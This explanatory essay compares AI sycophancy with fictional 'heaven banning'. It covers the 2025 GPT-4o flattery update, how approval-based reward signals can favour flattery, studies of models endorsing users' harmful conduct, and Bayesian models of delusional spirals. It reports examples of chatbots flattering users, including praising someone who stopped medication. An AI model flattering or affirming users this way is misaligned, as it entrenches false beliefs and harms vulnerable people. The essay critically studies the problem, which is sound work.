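In 2025 and 2026, general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, like companion apps, caused trouble by agreeing with people too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. Flattering chatbots clearly resemble the bots around Albert Tallan, but few people seem to have made the comparison. Dated uses of "heaven banning" from January 2025 onwards are scarce. Yu and colleagues use the term in their 2026 study of SocialAI, but not for general-purpose chatbots. Writers on sycophancy use other comparisons. In Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025), for instance, the psychologist Luc LaFreniere likened chatbots to the echo chambers of social media.

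### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon began posting examples of its praise. According to the programmer Simon Willison, ChatGPT called one user's idea for a business selling literal "shit on a stick" genius, and the user joked that it was recommending a $30,000 investment. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, describes a more worrying exchange, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

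According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), nobody at the company set out to build a flattering chatbot. OpenAI trains a model on examples of ideal replies, then has it write its own replies and scores them with a set of reward signals. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

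The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but users can also favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked good separately but together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

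Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for a fifth of the total, the frank reply wins by 0.76 to 0.66. If it counts for half, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.70. The flattering reply wins whenever approval counts for more than 40%, so people adjusting the weights could cause the change without ever thinking about flattery.

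OpenAI's checks missed the problem. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in advance liked it. None of the pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI had not told its expert testers to look for it, though some of them said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the favourable user data, and later called this the wrong decision.

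OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. That night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. In the new version, which Willison published, OpenAI told the model to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". On Monday the company began restoring the previous model, a process that took about 24 hours.

Unlike a heaven ban, the flattery was not aimed at anyone in particular or deliberately planned, and OpenAI's published rules for its models forbade it. Users contributed to it, first through their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then by liking the test version.

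The Georgetown paper, written in July 2025, expressed doubt that the rollback had resolved much. It said OpenAI had published only general descriptions of its fixes, which no outsider had been able to verify. It also cited a warning from AI experts that more skilful flattery would be harder to detect.

### Chatbots and Reddit's judges

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues looked for flattery in ordinary advice. Earlier work had dealt with people already vulnerable to manipulation or delusion, while this study looked at everyone else. The 11 leading models they tested approved of what users had done 49% more often than people did, so if people approved in 40 cases out of 100, the models would approve in about 60.

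Part of the test used posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a subreddit where people describe a quarrel and strangers decide who was in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum had blamed the poster. According to Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026), the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. When users of another advice forum described harmful, illegal or deceptive behaviour, the models approved 47% of the time. One person admitted keeping someone waiting on a video call for 30 minutes for the fun of seeing them suffer. Some models called this hurtful, while others suggested the user was just setting a boundary.

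According to *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, an essay from the United Nations University, the models seldom told people outright that they were right. When a user admitted deceiving a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, the models often focused on the user's reasons and emotional complexity.

This is close to a comparison of Tallan's two Reddits. Real strangers told the posters that they had behaved badly, and AI often disagreed. But the models withheld approval about half the time, so ordinary assistants wouldn't reliably flatter users without special instructions. The human verdicts are also an imperfect standard, because people on these forums may have different moral standards from the wider public. The researchers acknowledged this limitation, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior*.

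Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people, all English speakers in the United States. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, which flattered only some of them. After a single conversation, those with the flattering version were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make peace. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Yet participants rated the two versions as equally objective.

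That last result weakens the SocialAI commenter's objection that constant agreement would make people suspicious, since they may not suspect agreement that sounds like neutral analysis. However, the experiment lasted only one conversation.

If people prefer flattery, companies have a reason to supply it. Schneier (2026), in *AI Chatbots and Trust*, highlights the paper's conclusion that there has been "little incentive for sycophancy to diminish", because users like it and it keeps them engaged. OpenAI's rollback is a partial counterexample, since the company withdrew a model that its test users had liked. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that summer, so many subscribers missed the old model's enthusiastic agreement that the company brought GPT-4o back, according to *AI chatbots can prioritize flattery over facts* (Eisikovits and Turner).

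### Newer models

The models in the *Science* study are now at least a year old, as Cheng and colleagues released a first version of the paper in October 2025. More recent figures for Anthropic's model Claude, which Willison quoted in May 2026, look better. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked for personal guidance, rising to 25% when the subject was relationships and 38% when it was spirituality. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 51% from Reddit, because most people asking for guidance have presumably not done anything that a forum would condemn. They do suggest that flattery persists most on subjects where nobody can easily check the answer. In October 2026, *Why do large language models agree with users* (Sandle, 2026) still described sycophancy as a weakness of many of the most sophisticated models.

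Developers can also bring sycophancy back by accident. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found that training a model to sound friendlier made it more likely to go along with false beliefs. For example, most models will say that coughing cannot stop a heart attack, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response" and encourage the idea. Companion apps need bots that sound like friends, as would a heaven ban, so the bots in both could agree with users more than their designers intended.

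### How agreement can entrench a false belief

An experiment with one conversation cannot show what happens after dozens. In February 2026, Kartik Chandra of MIT and colleagues published a mathematical model of these repeated conversations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. An ideal Bayesian is an imaginary person who assigns each belief a probability and revises it by exactly the right amount when new evidence arrives. Real people are worse at this, so if an ideal Bayesian can become deluded, care and intelligence alone won't protect anyone else.

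UNU's essay illustrates the process with the example of a user who thinks they have found a secret pattern in stock market data. The chatbot, which is biased towards agreement, affirms the hunch. The user treats the reply as evidence, becomes slightly more confident and proposes a bolder version, which the chatbot also affirms. Over dozens of turns, these small increases in confidence add up to near certainty.

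UNU overstates the case when it calls this outcome "structurally guaranteed" however sceptical the user is at first. A rational user who knew that the chatbot agreed with everything would learn nothing from its agreement and would not change their beliefs. The simplest version of the spiral needs a user who reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes that the replies are less biased than they are.

Chandra and colleagues also examined two remedies. One was to let the chatbot state only true facts. This does not stop the spiral, because the chatbot can still choose which facts to mention. Suppose ten facts bear on an idea, five for it and five against, and each favourable fact doubles the odds that the idea is right while each unfavourable one halves them. Someone who starts out 50% sure of the idea will still be 50% sure after hearing all ten, but will be 97% sure after hearing only the five favourable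 facts and taking them for a fair sample. Tallan's bots could mislead him about his ideas in the same way, and the only lie they would need is the one about who was speaking.

The other remedy was to warn the user. The researchers drew on the theory of Bayesian persuasion, in which a prosecutor can win more convictions by choosing what evidence to present, even if the judge knows about the bias. For example, suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no evidence about individuals, the judge convicts nobody. But the prosecutor can design an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows this, but convicts all 60 because an incriminated defendant is guilty half the time.

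The judge's average belief in guilt has not changed, since 60 defendants at 50% and 40 at zero still average 30%. The prosecutor has only brought more cases to the point where the judge acts. A warned chatbot user is in a similar position because the replies still contain some real information, so the user cannot simply ignore them. According to UNU, combining a warning with a restriction to facts reduced the spiral but did not eliminate it.

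### Ten admirers or one chatbot

A crowd adds another source of error, because people give more weight to ten opinions than to one. Suppose a user thinks an idea has a 50% chance of being good, and expects each independent person to agree with probability 0.7 if it is good and 0.3 if it is bad. Each agreement then multiplies the odds that the idea is good by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. One agreement raises the user's belief from 50% to 70%, and ten raise it to 99.98%. But if the ten are bots that agree with everything, their agreement is no evidence that the idea is good, and the correct figure is still 50%.

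One chatbot cannot achieve this by repeating itself. If it agrees with a user ten times, the user should count that as a single opinion, worth 70% at most under these assumptions. The chatbot can go further if it keeps offering new arguments, as in the MIT model. SocialAI users should likewise discount agreement among their many followers, since they know the followers run on a few models. Tallan has no reason to do this, because he thinks each of his admirers made up their own mind.

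But perfect agreement has a drawback. Even if an idea is good, ten independent people would all agree with it only about 3% of the time. Suppose the user initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the whole crowd is fake, and that a fake crowd would be certain to produce whatever pattern of replies appears, whether the idea is good or bad.

| Replies | Belief that the idea is good, with no suspicion | Belief with a 1% initial suspicion |
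|---|---|---|
| 1 agrees | 70% | 69.6% |
| 8 agree, 2 disagree | 99.4% | 95.5% |
| 10 agree | 99.98% | 79.1% |

After ten agreements out of ten, the user's suspicion that the crowd is fake rises from 1% to 42%, and the user is less sure of the idea than after eight agreements and two objections. This gives an operator another reason to keep a few critics.

Hardly anyone calculates like this. Real commenters also read each other's replies before writing their own, so ten replies provide less evidence than ten independent opinions.

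### How far the comparison holds

People who use ChatGPT know that it is a machine, have chosen to use it and can still talk to other people. The same is true of SocialAI's users, but not of Tallan.

Flattery does seem to have less effect when people know it comes from a machine. LaFreniere told Axios that sycophancy can spoil a chatbot's apparent empathy, because anything that reminds users they are talking to a robot breaks the illusion. The posters in the Zurich experiment had no such reminder. But the equal ratings for objectivity in Cheng and colleagues' experiments show that people can know they are talking to software and still not notice when it flatters them.

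Chatbot users also have a real choice, which subscribers exercised when they demanded GPT-4o back. But they had not chosen the April 2025 update. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so for a few days millions of people had a more flattering assistant than the one they had signed up for. In its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to let users choose from several default personalities. That would make ChatGPT more like SocialAI, where people choose what types of followers they get, and less like a heaven ban.

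The biggest difference from heaven banning is that chatbot users can still reach other people, but flattery may make them less inclined to do so. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that the effect named in their title, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, developed over time. When they offered participants a choice of AI response styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because of its advice. These findings point to a slower process than the mass isolation that Cosmos imagined, with people finding their friends harder work than before even though nobody has blocked anything.

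A Stanford analysis examined much heavier use, covering 391,000 messages from 19 people whom chatbots had harmed, an average of more than 20,000 each. According to The Daily Perspective's *Flattery and Romance* (2026), over 80% of the chatbots' replies were sycophantic, and conversations lasted twice as long when users expressed romantic interest. The researchers studied people who had already been harmed, so the analysis cannot show how common such cases are.

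The subreddit r/accelerate began as a forum for AI enthusiasts who found other technology forums too sceptical, according to the Latin Times. In 2025 one of its moderators announced that the team had been quietly banning people who thought they had made an incredible discovery, created a god or become one. The team had already banned over 100 people, and the numbers were rising, according to 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*. The moderator blamed chatbots, calling them "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines" ("glazing" is slang for excessive praise). This was a moderator's impression, not a diagnosis, and some of these people may have held such beliefs before they used a chatbot.

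On r/accelerate, the order of events was the reverse of that in Tallan's story. By the moderator's account, users already had AI admirers when the forum banned them. These seem to have been ordinary bans that the moderators had not announced, and the banned users could still post elsewhere. But they still had their chatbots and had lost a place where someone might have disagreed with them.
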